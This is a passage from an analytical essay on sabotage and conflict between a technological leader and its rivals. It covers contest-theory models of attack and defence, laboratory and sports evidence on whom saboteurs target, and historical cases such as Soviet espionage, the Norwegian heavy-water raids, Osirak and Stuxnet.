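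A leader that is more productive rather than larger can do even worse. In an example where each country has a budget of 10, country 1 makes four units of butter from each unit of its budget and country 2 makes only one. Country 1 therefore gives up four times as much butter per gun as country 2, so it buys 4.2 guns while country 2 buys 8.3. Country 1 produces 93% of the butter but has a one-in-three chance of keeping it.

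### When the richer side keeps its advantage

The paradox weakens when the gap is large. In the last row of the table, the poorer country has put its whole budget into guns and would buy more if it could. This happens once its budget falls below r/(r + 2) of its rival's, or one third when r = 1. The richer country then has the better chance, though its odds are only 55 to 45 when it has four times the budget.

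Hirshleifer found that the richer side gains ground only if the conflict is decisive enough, which here means a high r. With budgets of 16 and 4, the richer country wins 70% of the time when r = 2 and 85% when r = 4. It starts with 80% of the combined budgets, so it expects to gain ground only in the second case.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the equal-arming result also may not hold if each further unit of resources adds less to output than the last. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, model groups that fight each other while their members also fight over the group's resources. They find that the paradox holds within groups but not between them.

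The most important assumption for a technological race is that the winner takes everything both sides have produced. If the leader could keep half of what it produced out of the follower's reach, the follower would have less to gain from fighting.

### Fortifications and the choice not to attack

Guns in Hirshleifer's model serve for both attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate weapons, which take a rival's property, from fortifications, which protect one's own. The share of its property that the owner keeps is

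p = 1/(1 + θg/h),

where h is what the owner spends on fortifications, g is what the rival spends on weapons, and θ is the effectiveness of a unit of weapons relative to a unit of fortifications. If both sides spend the same amount and θ = 1, the owner keeps half.

The owner builds its fortifications first, and the rival sees them before it buys weapons. Let the property be worth n, let the fighting destroy a fraction β of whatever the rival seizes, and let each unit of resources produce α if neither side spends it on arms. The rival's first unit of weapons brings in (1 − β)θn/h and costs α. It will therefore buy no weapons at all if

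h ≥ (1 − β)θn/α.

Grossman and Kim call an outcome in which both sides have fortifications and neither has weapons a "nonaggressive equilibrium". The owner may prefer to build less and accept some losses. With weaker fortifications, the share it keeps is the square root of h divided by the amount needed for full deterrence. Weighing this share against the cost of fortifying, the owner chooses full deterrence if

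2(1 − β)θ ≤ 1.

When nothing gets destroyed, peace therefore requires weapons to be at most half as effective as fortifications. The next table applies the formulas to two equal countries, with α = 1 and β = 0. Each country has territory worth 10 and another 10 units to divide between production, fortifications and weapons.

| Relative effectiveness of weapons (θ) | Each side's fortifications | Each side's weapons | Share of own territory kept | Each side's final wealth |
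|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 100% | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 15 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 15 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.9 | 25% | 16.9 |

Peace can use up as many resources as war. In the second row nobody attacks, but each country spends half its resources on fortifications. Both are richer in the last row, because they spend less on arms and each seizes as much as it loses. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) also finds, in a model of two states, that a greater advantage for the attacker can lead to better outcomes. In the table, the better outcome depends on conquest doing no damage.

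If the fighting destroys half of what an attacker seizes, there is less to gain from attacking, so full deterrence is worthwhile for values of θ up to 1 instead of 0.5. This does not carry over to sabotage, because a saboteur wants the prize for winning the contest, not the rival's goods, and may be willing to destroy all of them.

*領有権をめぐる紛争と生産性格差* (東, 2012), a Japanese paper on territorial disputes, extends the model to countries with different technologies. Deterrence is harder when the attacker is unproductive, because it gives up little output by arming, and when the defender is productive, because it gives up more output by fortifying. A technological leader facing a backward rival is in this position. If a unit of resources produces twice as much for the defender as for the attacker, full deterrence is worthwhile only if θ is at most 0.25. The value of the territory does not affect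 how the two sides divide it, because attack and defence both grow in proportion to that value.

東 also shows that the order of moves is essential. If both sides choose their fortifications and weapons at the same time, each always buys some weapons, because neither can deter the other with fortifications that the other has not yet seen. For θ = 0.5, each country in the table would then keep only two thirds of its own territory. In the previous section, a leader could protect itself by hiding its progress, but its defences deter attacks only if rivals know about them.

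Grossman, writing alone, observes that countries which settle a territorial dispute peacefully rarely agree to leave the border unfortified. While Britain and the United States negotiated the Oregon Treaty of 1846, which divided the Oregon territory between them, Britain was fortifying Vancouver Island and the area around the Great Lakes. Grossman argues that a settlement holds only if both sides expect to do better under it than by going to war and can believe each other's promises not to attack. These conditions can stop holding as old fortifications become obsolete, so a peaceful border may not stay secure.

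### Deterring poorer rivals or tolerating them

A rich contestant does not always find deterrence worthwhile. In *Inequality, Predation and Welfare* (Grossman and Kim, 1996), people can either produce or live by taking from those who do. The rich jointly decide how much producers should spend on guarding their output. They can set spending high enough that the poor prefer to produce, or keep it low and accept the losses.

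They choose deterrence if

number of poor per rich person ≥ [γθ/(1 − γθ)] × (rich person's output ÷ poor person's output − 1),

where θ is now the effectiveness of predators relative to guarding and γ measures how much guarding costs. Suppose γθ = 1/2, so the term in square brackets is 1. With three poor people for every rich one, the rich deter predation as long as they produce no more than four times as much as the poor. Beyond that, honest work pays the poor so little in comparison that keeping them at it takes too much guarding. When the poor are few, the rich tolerate predation because they lose little to it.

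Tolerating attacks can be short-sighted. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) follows a rich dynasty and a poor one over several generations. The rich dynasty at first tolerates the poor one's predation, but its property becomes less secure as the predator grows richer relative to it. Eventually it builds enough defences to stop the predation, and from then on it accumulates capital more slowly than it did while tolerating the losses. A leader that ignores small attacks because the attackers are far behind may similarly be helping them advance, if they profit from what they take.

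*The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández and Mazzuca, 2015) applies a similar argument to the first civilisations. Their prosperity attracted predators, and the resulting insecurity discouraged the investment that creates prosperity. More productive land makes conflict worse if the means of defence are fixed, but it can lead to security if people can improve them.

### What an attack costs the leader

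The following example applies this reasoning to sabotage. A leader has 10 units, of which it puts x into production and d into defence. Its rivals spend 2 on attack, and the leader's surviving output is

x · d/(d + 2).

The best choice is d = 2.9 and x = 7.1, which leaves 4.2. Two units of attack therefore cost the leader 5.8 units, of which it diverts 2.9 to defence and loses 2.9 to the damage. These two losses are always equal at the best choice. For any budget R and attack A, the leader is left with

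(√(R + A) − √A)².

If defence is s times as effective as attack, the same formula applies with the attack divided by s. Two followers with 5 units each now join the example. Each spends 1 unit on attacking the leader and 4 on its own output, which nobody attacks.

| Effectiveness of defence relative to attack (s) | Leader's defence | Leader's production | Leader's surviving output | Each follower's output |
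|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 6 | 2.0 | 4 |

The leader has twice the resources of either follower in every row, so a count of budgets, staff or equipment would always show the same large lead. But the leader's surviving output is only 5% higher than a follower's when attack and defence are equally effective, and it is lower than a follower's when attack is twice as effective as defence.

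Each follower still has an incentive to free ride. With s = 1 and the lottery rule, their joint attack raises each one's chance of winning from 25% to 33%. But a follower that left the attack to the other and put all 5 units into its own output would win about 35% of the time.

A larger leader is better protected if the attack stays the same size, because a given defence covers all of its output. Doubling the leader's budget to 20 raises its surviving output from 4.2 to 10.7. If its rivals also double their attack, its surviving output only doubles.

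The rivals might instead choose their attack after seeing the leader's defences, as in *Swords or Plowshares?* Suppose they act as one attacker, s = 1, and destroying all the leader's output would be worth W to them, with partial destruction worth proportionally less. Their first unit of attack is then worth W/d, so they leave the leader alone if d is at least W. The leader should deter them completely if W is no more than a third of its budget, and otherwise spend exactly a third of its budget on defence and accept some damage. With W = 3, the leader spends 3 on defence, suffers no attack and keeps 7 units, so a leader can lose nearly a third of its output to the threat even if nobody attacks. With W = 6, it spends 3.3 on defence, its rivals spend 1.1 on attack, and it keeps 5.

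In all these formulas, doubling both attack and defence leaves the result of the fighting unchanged, which may not be realistic. Garfinkel (2019), a different Garfinkel from Skaperdas's co-author, models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit flaws in software. In both cases, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender once it is high enough. In a cyberattack, for instance, a small team of defenders may leave many flaws for attackers to find, while a large one may find most of them first. A value of s measured in a minor skirmish could therefore be a poor guide to a major conflict.

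### Defending every link

Many projects stop if any one of several inputs fails. A factory may need power, a rare material and a particular machine, and a data centre needs electricity and cooling. If a project needs ten inputs and each independently has a 90% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that all ten survive is about 35%.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win on only one. They find that with many fronts the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if she has an advantage on each. Sometimes she makes no effort and surrenders.

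A calculation under the lottery rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose both sides value the result equally and a unit of defence is s times as effective as a unit of attack. If both fight, they spend the same amount on each front, and the defender holds any one front with probability s/(s + 1). Her expected payoff, as a share of the prize V, is

[s/(s + 1)]ⁿ × [1 − n/(s + 1)]

for n fronts. She gains from fighting only if there are fewer than s + 1 of them. When defence is three times as effective as attack, she expects 28% of the prize with two fronts, 11% with three and nothing with four. With more than four she would lose by defending them all at this level, so she must sometimes give up.

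Additional links also reduce the leader's surviving output in the budget example. Suppose its work has to pass through two links, and attack and defence are equally effective. The rivals spend 1 on each link, and the leader splits its defence equally between them. The leader does best by spending 4 on defence and 6 on production. Two thirds of the output reaching each link gets through, so 2.7 units survive instead of 4.2. With four links and the same total attack, 1.3 units survive.

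Under the lottery rule, attackers do the most damage by spreading their effort evenly over the links. If the larger force always wins, they do better by attacking one link at random, because the defender cannot cover them all. In laboratory experiments on such networks, attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time when the larger force always won. They also did so almost 45% of the time under the lottery rule, even though spreading their effort would have worked better. A concentrated attack may therefore surprise defenders who expect an even one.

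Redundancy reduces the leader's losses because the attackers have to defeat the spare as well. If the leader in the example has two interchangeable links, either of which can carry its whole output, the attack destroys only the output that neither link can carry. The leader then does best by spending 2.3 units on defence and 7.7 on production, and 6.0 units survive, compared with 4.2 for a single link. The spare is therefore worth having if it uses less than about 2.4 of the leader's 10 units.

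The benefit is even greater when a project has many links. Adding an equally strong spare to each of the ten links with a 90% chance of survival would raise the chance of keeping all ten working from 35% to 90%. But the spares have to fail independently. Two machines that share a power line or come from the only supplier may both stop after a single attack. One unprotected shared link can make even a well-defended leader easy to sabotage.

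### Attack and defence in election campaigns

Candidates also have to divide limited time and money. A front-runner who answers an attack has less of both left for self-promotion, so even a charge that voters reject has some effect. The time and money needed for defence depend largely on what is true and what voters already believe.

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, include political campaigning among conflicts in which the weapons are arguments instead of arms. Their formula for such conflicts can describe a dispute over a damaging charge. In its simplest form, if the accused candidate spends A on rebutting the charge and the opponent spends B on spreading it, the chance that voters side with the accused is

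πψA / [πψA + (1 − π)(1 − ψ)B].

Here ψ measures how much the evidence favours the accused, and π measures how much voters initially favour the accused's side. Both equal one half when neither side has an advantage. If the charge is false and the truth is fairly easy to show, ψ might be 0.75. With neutral voters, the opponent then has to spend three times as much as the accused for an even chance of being believed. If π is 0.25 instead, the accused has to match the opponent's spending for an even chance.

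A charge that rests on facts is harder to answer. In an example from Chowdhury and Gürtler, the soup company Progresso advertised that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing the flavour enhancer MSG, and Campbell's soup sales in the United States fell by 4–5%. Other attacks make no claim that the victim could refute. Before the British election of 1997, the Conservative Party ran an advertisement showing the Labour leader, Tony Blair, with demonic eyes.

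## Whom contestants attack in sport, work and the laboratory

The models differ in their predictions about who attacks whom. If the highest output wins, followers should aim at the leader. Under the lottery rule, the leader has the strongest motive to attack, and a follower may gain as much by damaging another follower as by damaging the leader. To test these predictions, researchers need to know who sabotaged whom, which saboteurs usually try to hide. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that there are hardly any field studies outside sport. One exception is a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. That suggests people treat colleagues as rivals, but a lower average level of help could mean that everyone got a little less or that the best workers got none.

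Sports have referees who watch for foul play and record it, so most of the field evidence comes from there.

### Judo and football

In judo, a perfect throw wins the fight at once, so a fighter in trouble may break the rules, for instance by bending back the opponent's finger to loosen a grip. Referees punish this with a penalty, the shido. Until the end of 2008, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent a small score. From 2009 it brought only a warning, which in effect allowed each fighter one free act of sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) compared all 1,422 fights at the world championships of 2007 and 2009. The share of fighters with at least one penalty rose from 34% to 58%, and the average number of penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. Penalties had been falling before the change, so a long-term trend doesn't explain the increase.

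They also ranked the fighters in each weight class from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Fighters broke the rules more often against highly ranked opponents, and highly ranked fighters broke them less often. They estimated that facing the strongest opponent instead of the weakest had almost three quarters as large an effect as the rule change, and that the fighter's own rank had about a quarter as large an effect as the rule change. Still, the correlation between the opponent's rank and the number of penalties was only 0.15, so the opponent's rank accounts for about 2% of the variation in penalties.

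Part of this pattern may have causes other than strategy. A fighter under constant attack has more occasions to defend illegally, and referees give a shido for passivity, which may be a sign of exhaustion. Fights between badly matched fighters probably end early with a perfect throw more often, which leaves less time for penalties.

*Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, 2013) studies German professional football. In its model, favourites gain more than underdogs from productive effort, and effort and sabotage are substitutes, so underdogs are more tempted to sabotage. *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, an earlier summary of the research by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, covers 765 top-division matches between 2005 and 2008. It measures the gap between teams by betting odds, effort by each team's share of successful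 tackles, and sabotage by its share of fouls. Favourites relied more on tackles and underdogs more on fouls, and unequal matches were less intense. But a team that rarely has the ball has more occasions to foul, and its share of fouls also rises if the other team commits fewer.

Both studies suggest that the stronger side suffers more sabotage. Neither can show that followers would single out a leader among several rivals, because a judoka fighting the champion has only one opponent to foul. Weak contestants may sabotage more only because they gain little from playing fairly. Contests between two sides also cannot test whether followers free ride, because no third contestant would benefit from the attack.

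### Choosing between two rivals

In *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (2004), Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues let contestants choose whom to attack. Students in Bonn played 30 rounds in fixed groups of three under the lottery rule. Underdogs paid 40% more than favourites for each unit of effort. At the start of each round, every player could raise the unit cost of either rival or both. One attack raised a victim's cost by 20% and two raised it by 40%, so two attacks on a favourite removed its advantage over an underdog whom nobody had attacked. All three players saw the resulting costs before choosing their effort.

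Saboteurs were anonymous in one version, while the computer named them in the other. The table shows how often players attacked when they had the opportunity.

| Group | Attacker and target | Anonymous | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourite, two underdogs | Underdog attacks favourite | 74% | 56% |
| | Underdog attacks other underdog | 67% | 42% |
| | Favourite attacks underdog | 50% | 61% |
| Two favourites, one underdog | Favourite attacks other favourite | 61% | 42% |
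| | Favourite attacks underdog | 55% | 36% |
| | Underdog attacks favourite | 50% | 43% |
| Three favourites | Each attacks each | 48% | 54% |

Whenever players could choose between a stronger and a weaker rival, they attacked the stronger one more often, but the differences were small. The only clearly significant one was underdogs' preference for attacking the favourite when the computer identified the saboteurs. Favourites' preference for attacking each other was weakly significant when saboteurs were anonymous.

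An attack cost 5 units of the experimental currency, and the winner received 1,000 more than the losers. Players who cared only about money should therefore have attacked both rivals in every round. They could afford to attack both, so they never had to choose between targets.

If they had been forced to choose, the weaker rival was actually the better target. In this contest, a player with unit cost c₁ wins with probability

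p₁ = 1 − 2c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

once everyone has chosen the best level of effort, so an attack helps by raising the sum of the costs. The same percentage increase adds more to a cost that is already high. Take an underdog facing a favourite and another underdog, with nobody attacking yet. Its chance of winning is 26.3%. Attacking the favourite raises this to 30.0%, and attacking the other underdog raises it to 31.4%. After subtracting the cost of effort, the first attack is worth 21 units of currency and the second 29. The preference for attacking favourites is therefore hard to explain by these incentives. Players may have used a rule of thumb, or they may have doubted that a weak rival would cut back as much as the model predicts.

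The attacks did little to even out the chances of winning. In the anonymous groups with one favourite, the favourite won 43% of the rounds and each underdog won 28%. The model predicts 47% for the favourite if all three players suffer the same number of attacks. The complete levelling in Münster's model could not occur here because each player could do only a fixed amount of damage to each rival.

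Each combination of players and information had only ten groups, which makes it easy to miss a real difference or to find one by chance. The instructions also avoided the word "sabotage" and asked players to give each rival an A or a B. Harbring and Irlenbusch later found in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2011) that participants did less damage when the experimenters called it sabotage. The attack rates in the table may therefore be higher than they would be among people who thought of these choices as sabotage.

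### Retaliation

When the computer named the saboteurs, players were more likely to attack someone who had attacked them in the previous round. The difference was highly significant in groups that mixed favourites and underdogs, and weakly significant in groups of equals. Some of it may reflect lasting hostility within a group rather than retaliation, since two aggressive players who attack each other every round would produce the same pattern.

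The prospect of retaliation seems to have reduced sabotage in the mixed groups. With one favourite, the underdogs used 70% of their opportunities to attack when they were anonymous and 49% when the computer named the attackers. With two favourites, the favourites' rate fell from 58% to 39%. The lone favourite or underdog in a mixed group did not change their behaviour significantly, perhaps because both rivals were of the same type, so they always knew which type had attacked them. In groups of equals, the rate rose slightly, but not significantly.

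Anonymity also made retaliation less accurate. In the anonymous groups with two favourites, a favourite who had suffered one attack could not tell which rival was responsible. In the next round, such favourites attacked both rivals 46% of the time and only one rival 25% of the time. When they knew who had attacked them, they attacked both rivals 21% of the time and only one 40% of the time. Concealing an attack may therefore expose a third party to retaliation for it.

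Naming the saboteurs led underdogs facing a single favourite to cut their attacks on each other by 25 percentage points and their attacks on the favourite by 18. The favourite suffered fewer attacks than before, but the underdogs aimed a larger share of their attacks at it. Harbring and colleagues had expected underdogs to form a tacit alliance of this kind, but found clear evidence of it only when players knew who had attacked them.

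Repeated contests between the same two people can also restrain sabotage. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) had participants do a real task and compete against either the same opponent throughout or a new one each time. Participants with a fixed opponent chose sabotage less often, though it was not lower on every measure. They also performed worse at the task, because the less able among them achieved little. Fear of retaliation could explain the lower rate of sabotage, but so could discouragement, since a participant who keeps losing to the same person may stop trying to win, whether by effort or by sabotage. Because each participant had only one opponent at a time, the experiment could not show how people choose which rival to sabotage.

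Retaliation can restrain sabotage only if there is another round and the victim can still hit back. A contestant who expects one successful attack to decide the contest has less reason to fear retaliation.

### Sabotage between close competitors

The largest dataset on levelling comes from horse racing. Brown and Chowdhury (2017), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, examined 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012, about 60% of them handicaps, in which the better horses carry more weight. The favourite won 41% of the ordinary races and 28% of the handicaps. To measure sabotage, they used 1,099 cases in which stewards found a jockey guilty of interfering with another horse, for example by riding into its path. The rate was almost 50% higher in handicaps (0.68% of runners) than in ordinary races (0.46%).

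Interference was also more common in ordinary races with close betting odds, which suggests that the closeness of a race matters as well as the weights. It helped the saboteurs, who finished on average 1.43 places higher than the betting had predicted.

Horses in a close race spend more time near each other, so they are also more likely to collide by accident. Brown and Chowdhury left out cases that the stewards judged accidental, but a guilty verdict does not prove that the jockey meant to do harm. In one of their examples, the stewards suspended a jockey for careless riding because he had let his horse drift to the right. The victim is not always a serious rival, either. The jockey Lester Piggott, who took another rider's whip during a race in France in 1979, later said that his victim had no chance of winning. Comparing handicaps with ordinary races shows how levelling affects the amount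 of sabotage, but not whether jockeys single out the best horse.

*Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants* (2023) used fouls and cards in European football matches to measure how sabotage changed with the score. Yellow cards were most common when one goal separated the teams, and fouls became less frequent as the margin grew in either direction. Weaker teams fouled more and received more yellow cards, but neither the score nor the gap in strength affected red cards. However, favourites who were losing badly were more likely than losing underdogs to play more unfairly. They had little left to gain from fouling, so frustration may explain this better than strategy.

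A contest with many entrants gives saboteurs far more targets to choose from. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* tests its model with data from Threadless, a company that runs online design contests in which members rate one another's entries anonymously. The ten years of data include 38 million ratings that 75,000 people gave to more than 150,000 designs. Members do not enter every contest, so the researchers could compare the ratings people gave as competitors with those they gave when they had nothing to win. They also used a change in the rating rules and a change in the incentives to rule out other explanations.

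Less skilled members promoted their own designs but didn't sabotage anyone. As members became more skilled, they promoted themselves less and increasingly marked down their closest competitors, who were other highly skilled members. They were lenient towards members who didn't threaten their chances, and *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* suggests that this leniency may help them justify their harshness towards serious rivals.

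Low ratings made less skilled victims less likely to enter future contests, but made highly skilled ones more likely to. Sabotage at Threadless therefore did not drive out the most skilled members, although it can in Münster's model. One possible reason is that a few low ratings do little damage to a good design when hundreds of people rate it.

These results fit the lottery rule better than an alliance of followers against the leader. A weak designer who marks down the best entry gains almost nothing, because hundreds of other entrants share the benefit. Strong designers have better odds of winning, so they have more to gain. But a skilled designer's closest competitors are also the strongest, so the data do not clearly distinguish a preference for attacking leaders from one for attacking near equals.

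### Sabotage with nothing to win

Some people harm their rivals even when they have nothing to gain. Engel and Simon (2025), in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*, asked 560 participants, mostly students, to count digits in tables as quickly as they could. All but a control group worked in anonymous pairs. In half the pairs, participants could pay to lengthen the other person's recorded time, and had to decide before starting work.

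When the faster member of a pair received a bonus of €2.50, 56% of participants paid for sabotage. Without a bonus, 32% did so when they knew they would learn each other's times, and 23% did so even when they knew they would not. A second experiment, with 56 people who first had to pass a test on the rules, found a rate of 27% when there was no bonus and participants knew they would not learn each other's times.

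This behaviour is closer to spite than to sabotage, because there was no prize or comparison of results, although Engel and Simon suggest that some participants may have wanted to strike first. That would have been a mistake, since the computer carried out only one person's decision in each pair. The bonus more than doubled the rate, so incentives also mattered. But some of the fouls and low ratings in the field studies may also have had no strategic purpose, especially where the attacker had little to lose.

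In Engel and Simon's experiment, participants worked about 9 seconds faster on a task of roughly 150 seconds when sabotage was possible. The possibility of sabotage reduced effort in the experiments described earlier by Charness and colleagues on status and by Carpenter and colleagues on understating rivals' work. Engel and Simon point out that their participants chose whether to sabotage before they knew how they were doing, so nobody could become complacent after taking the lead or lose heart after falling behind. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a threat at the start of an even contest, not after a leader emerges.

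### Whether the size of the gap explains the difference

Some studies find that the strongest contestant suffers the most sabotage, and others find that sabotage is greatest between near equals. Both findings can be true, because the first compares contestants within a contest and the second compares different contests. In the European football data, weaker teams fouled more, and both sides fouled less as the margin grew. A contest with a large gap can therefore have little sabotage overall, while the stronger side still suffers most of it.

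The gap matters partly because followers stop attacking when they see little hope of winning. The weakest designers at Threadless sabotaged nobody. In the anonymous Bonn groups, underdogs used 74% of their opportunities to attack a single favourite but only 50% when there were two favourites. Each favourite had the same cost advantage in both cases, but the underdog's own chance of winning differed. In the model, if nobody sabotages, that chance is 26% against one favourite and 18% against two. Having more strong rivals can therefore discourage sabotage even when the gap to each of them stays the same.

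It is less certain that making a contest closer increases sabotage. *The Lifecycle of Affirmative Action Policies and Its Effect on Effort* (Chowdhury, Danilov and Kocher, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants sabotaged less if the contest had included a handicap or a head start from the beginning. Removing the handicap or head start significantly increased sabotage. This is the opposite of the result from horse racing, and familiarity with the rules cannot easily explain the difference, since jockeys are used to handicaps too. Some of the extra interference in handicap races may be accidental, because closely matched horses, unlike laboratory participants, crowd together on the track.

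In the judo results, sabotage seems to keep increasing with the opponent's strength, but the estimates assume that each step up the ranking has the same effect, so they could miss a fall in sabotage against opponents who are almost unbeatable. Münster's model predicts such a fall once a leader is too far ahead for its rivals to catch. An experiment to test that prediction would have to give followers several possible targets and a limited budget for sabotage, then gradually increase the leader's advantage. The Bonn experiment offered a choice of targets, but it had only one size of advantage and let players attack everyone.

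## What espionage and sabotage did to earlier state programmes, and what has reached AI so far

Researchers can compare contests with and without sabotage in sport and in the laboratory. But a state builds its first nuclear bomb only once, so any estimate of how long sabotage delayed it depends on a judgement about how fast the work would otherwise have gone. Historians disagree about this in the best-known cases, and in one they disagree about whether the attack slowed the programme or sped it up.

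### Soviet spies and the American bomb

The Soviet Union caught up with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, partly by copying it. This was espionage but not sabotage, because it didn't slow the Americans down. The US Department of Energy history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995) dates the first Soviet report of British and American interest in a bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the US Army created the organisation that ran the project. Three spies, each unaware of the other two, later worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the theoretical division. German and Japanese intelligence never got anyone inside.

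American secrecy about nuclear research helped reveal that the research was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American publications on nuclear fission had suddenly dwindled to almost nothing, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him. In the models, contestants who hide a lead also risk revealing it by hiding it.

The US Office of Scientific and Technical Information estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came 49 months after the first American one and used an almost identical design. On this estimate, the gap would have been 61 to 67 months without espionage, so spying removed between a fifth and just over a quarter of the lead the United States would otherwise have had.

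In *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) thinks it is very hard to quantify how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme. Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and repeated all the work themselves. Most of the labour in making a bomb goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, and they had to solve most of the problems in that work on their own. Still, a team that repeats a calculation may save time by knowing which approach worked. Wellerstein adds that well-informed generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted secrecy to make catching up harder and to gain time, and did not expect it to preserve the American monopoly for ever.

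Groves had little idea how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, he gave three different ranges within three months in 1945, including an estimate of ten years in September. The bomb took four years, and even if spies saved 18 months, it would have taken only about five and a half years without them. Groves's misjudgement of Soviet ability was therefore much larger than the estimated effect of the theft.

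### Heavy water in Norway

German physicists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, for a nuclear reactor. They got it from the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which the Allies believed was the main bottleneck in a German bomb programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several attacks on this supply. British commandos failed in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant, which lost a few months of production. When the Germans tried to move heavy water and equipment out of Norway by ferry in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.

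The few months of lost production probably delayed German experiments rather than a bomb, because the German project was far behind the American one and never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. The Allies had attacked a follower because they feared it might be the leader. Given what they knew, this may still have been sensible. Losing the war would have harmed them far more than the raids did, and the plant was a single target that the Germans could not easily replace.

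### Osirak

In June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had probably tried sabotage first. In April 1979 unidentified men blew up part of the reactor in France shortly before its shipment. Time's *Attack* put the resulting delay at two years, but Fields says in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the reactor was in Iraq by July 1980, so the delay would have been at most 15 months.

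Israel claimed that the air raid set Iraq back by at least a decade, and Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later put the delay at up to 15 years. Such claims assume that the reactor would soon have produced enough plutonium for a bomb, which is about 5 kg for even the most compact design. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made, and they differ by a factor of 25.

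| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi programme | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israelis | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

These time estimates all assume that nobody would have stopped Iraq, but Reiter thinks somebody would have. If he is right, the reactor Israel destroyed would never have produced a weapon. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day, international inspectors visited regularly, and France could have cut off the fuel.

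Saddam Hussein responded to the raid by releasing Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and putting him to work on a secret programme. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller, tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main research site. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins, while it continued the weapons work out of their sight. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their factories.

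Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The bombing also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. A classified State Department assessment had warned that the raid might have done more harm than good, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021).

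Tamsett's strongest evidence is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors dismantled the programme. He argues that without the raid Iraq could have kept working towards a plutonium bomb and avoided the problems of enriching uranium. Reiter replies that the Iraqis had also not yet solved problems common to both kinds of bomb, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

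The outcome also depended on the Gulf War, which nobody in 1981 could have counted on. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough for the war to end the programme for good. A short delay can be decisive if another event stops the programme before the delay ends, but the raid is then only part of the reason it stopped.

The bombing itself appears to have cost Israel far less than guarding against retaliation. Aviam Sela, who flew in one of the command aircraft, put the direct cost of the attack at about $10 million in a lecture reported in iHLS's *Destroying the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*. By 1990, Israel had spent another $90 million on protecting state facilities.

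### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged the fast-spinning centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. Morton writes in *A Fierce Domain Stuxnet* that its makers designed it to damage the centrifuges permanently. It disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges, according to widely reported outside estimates.

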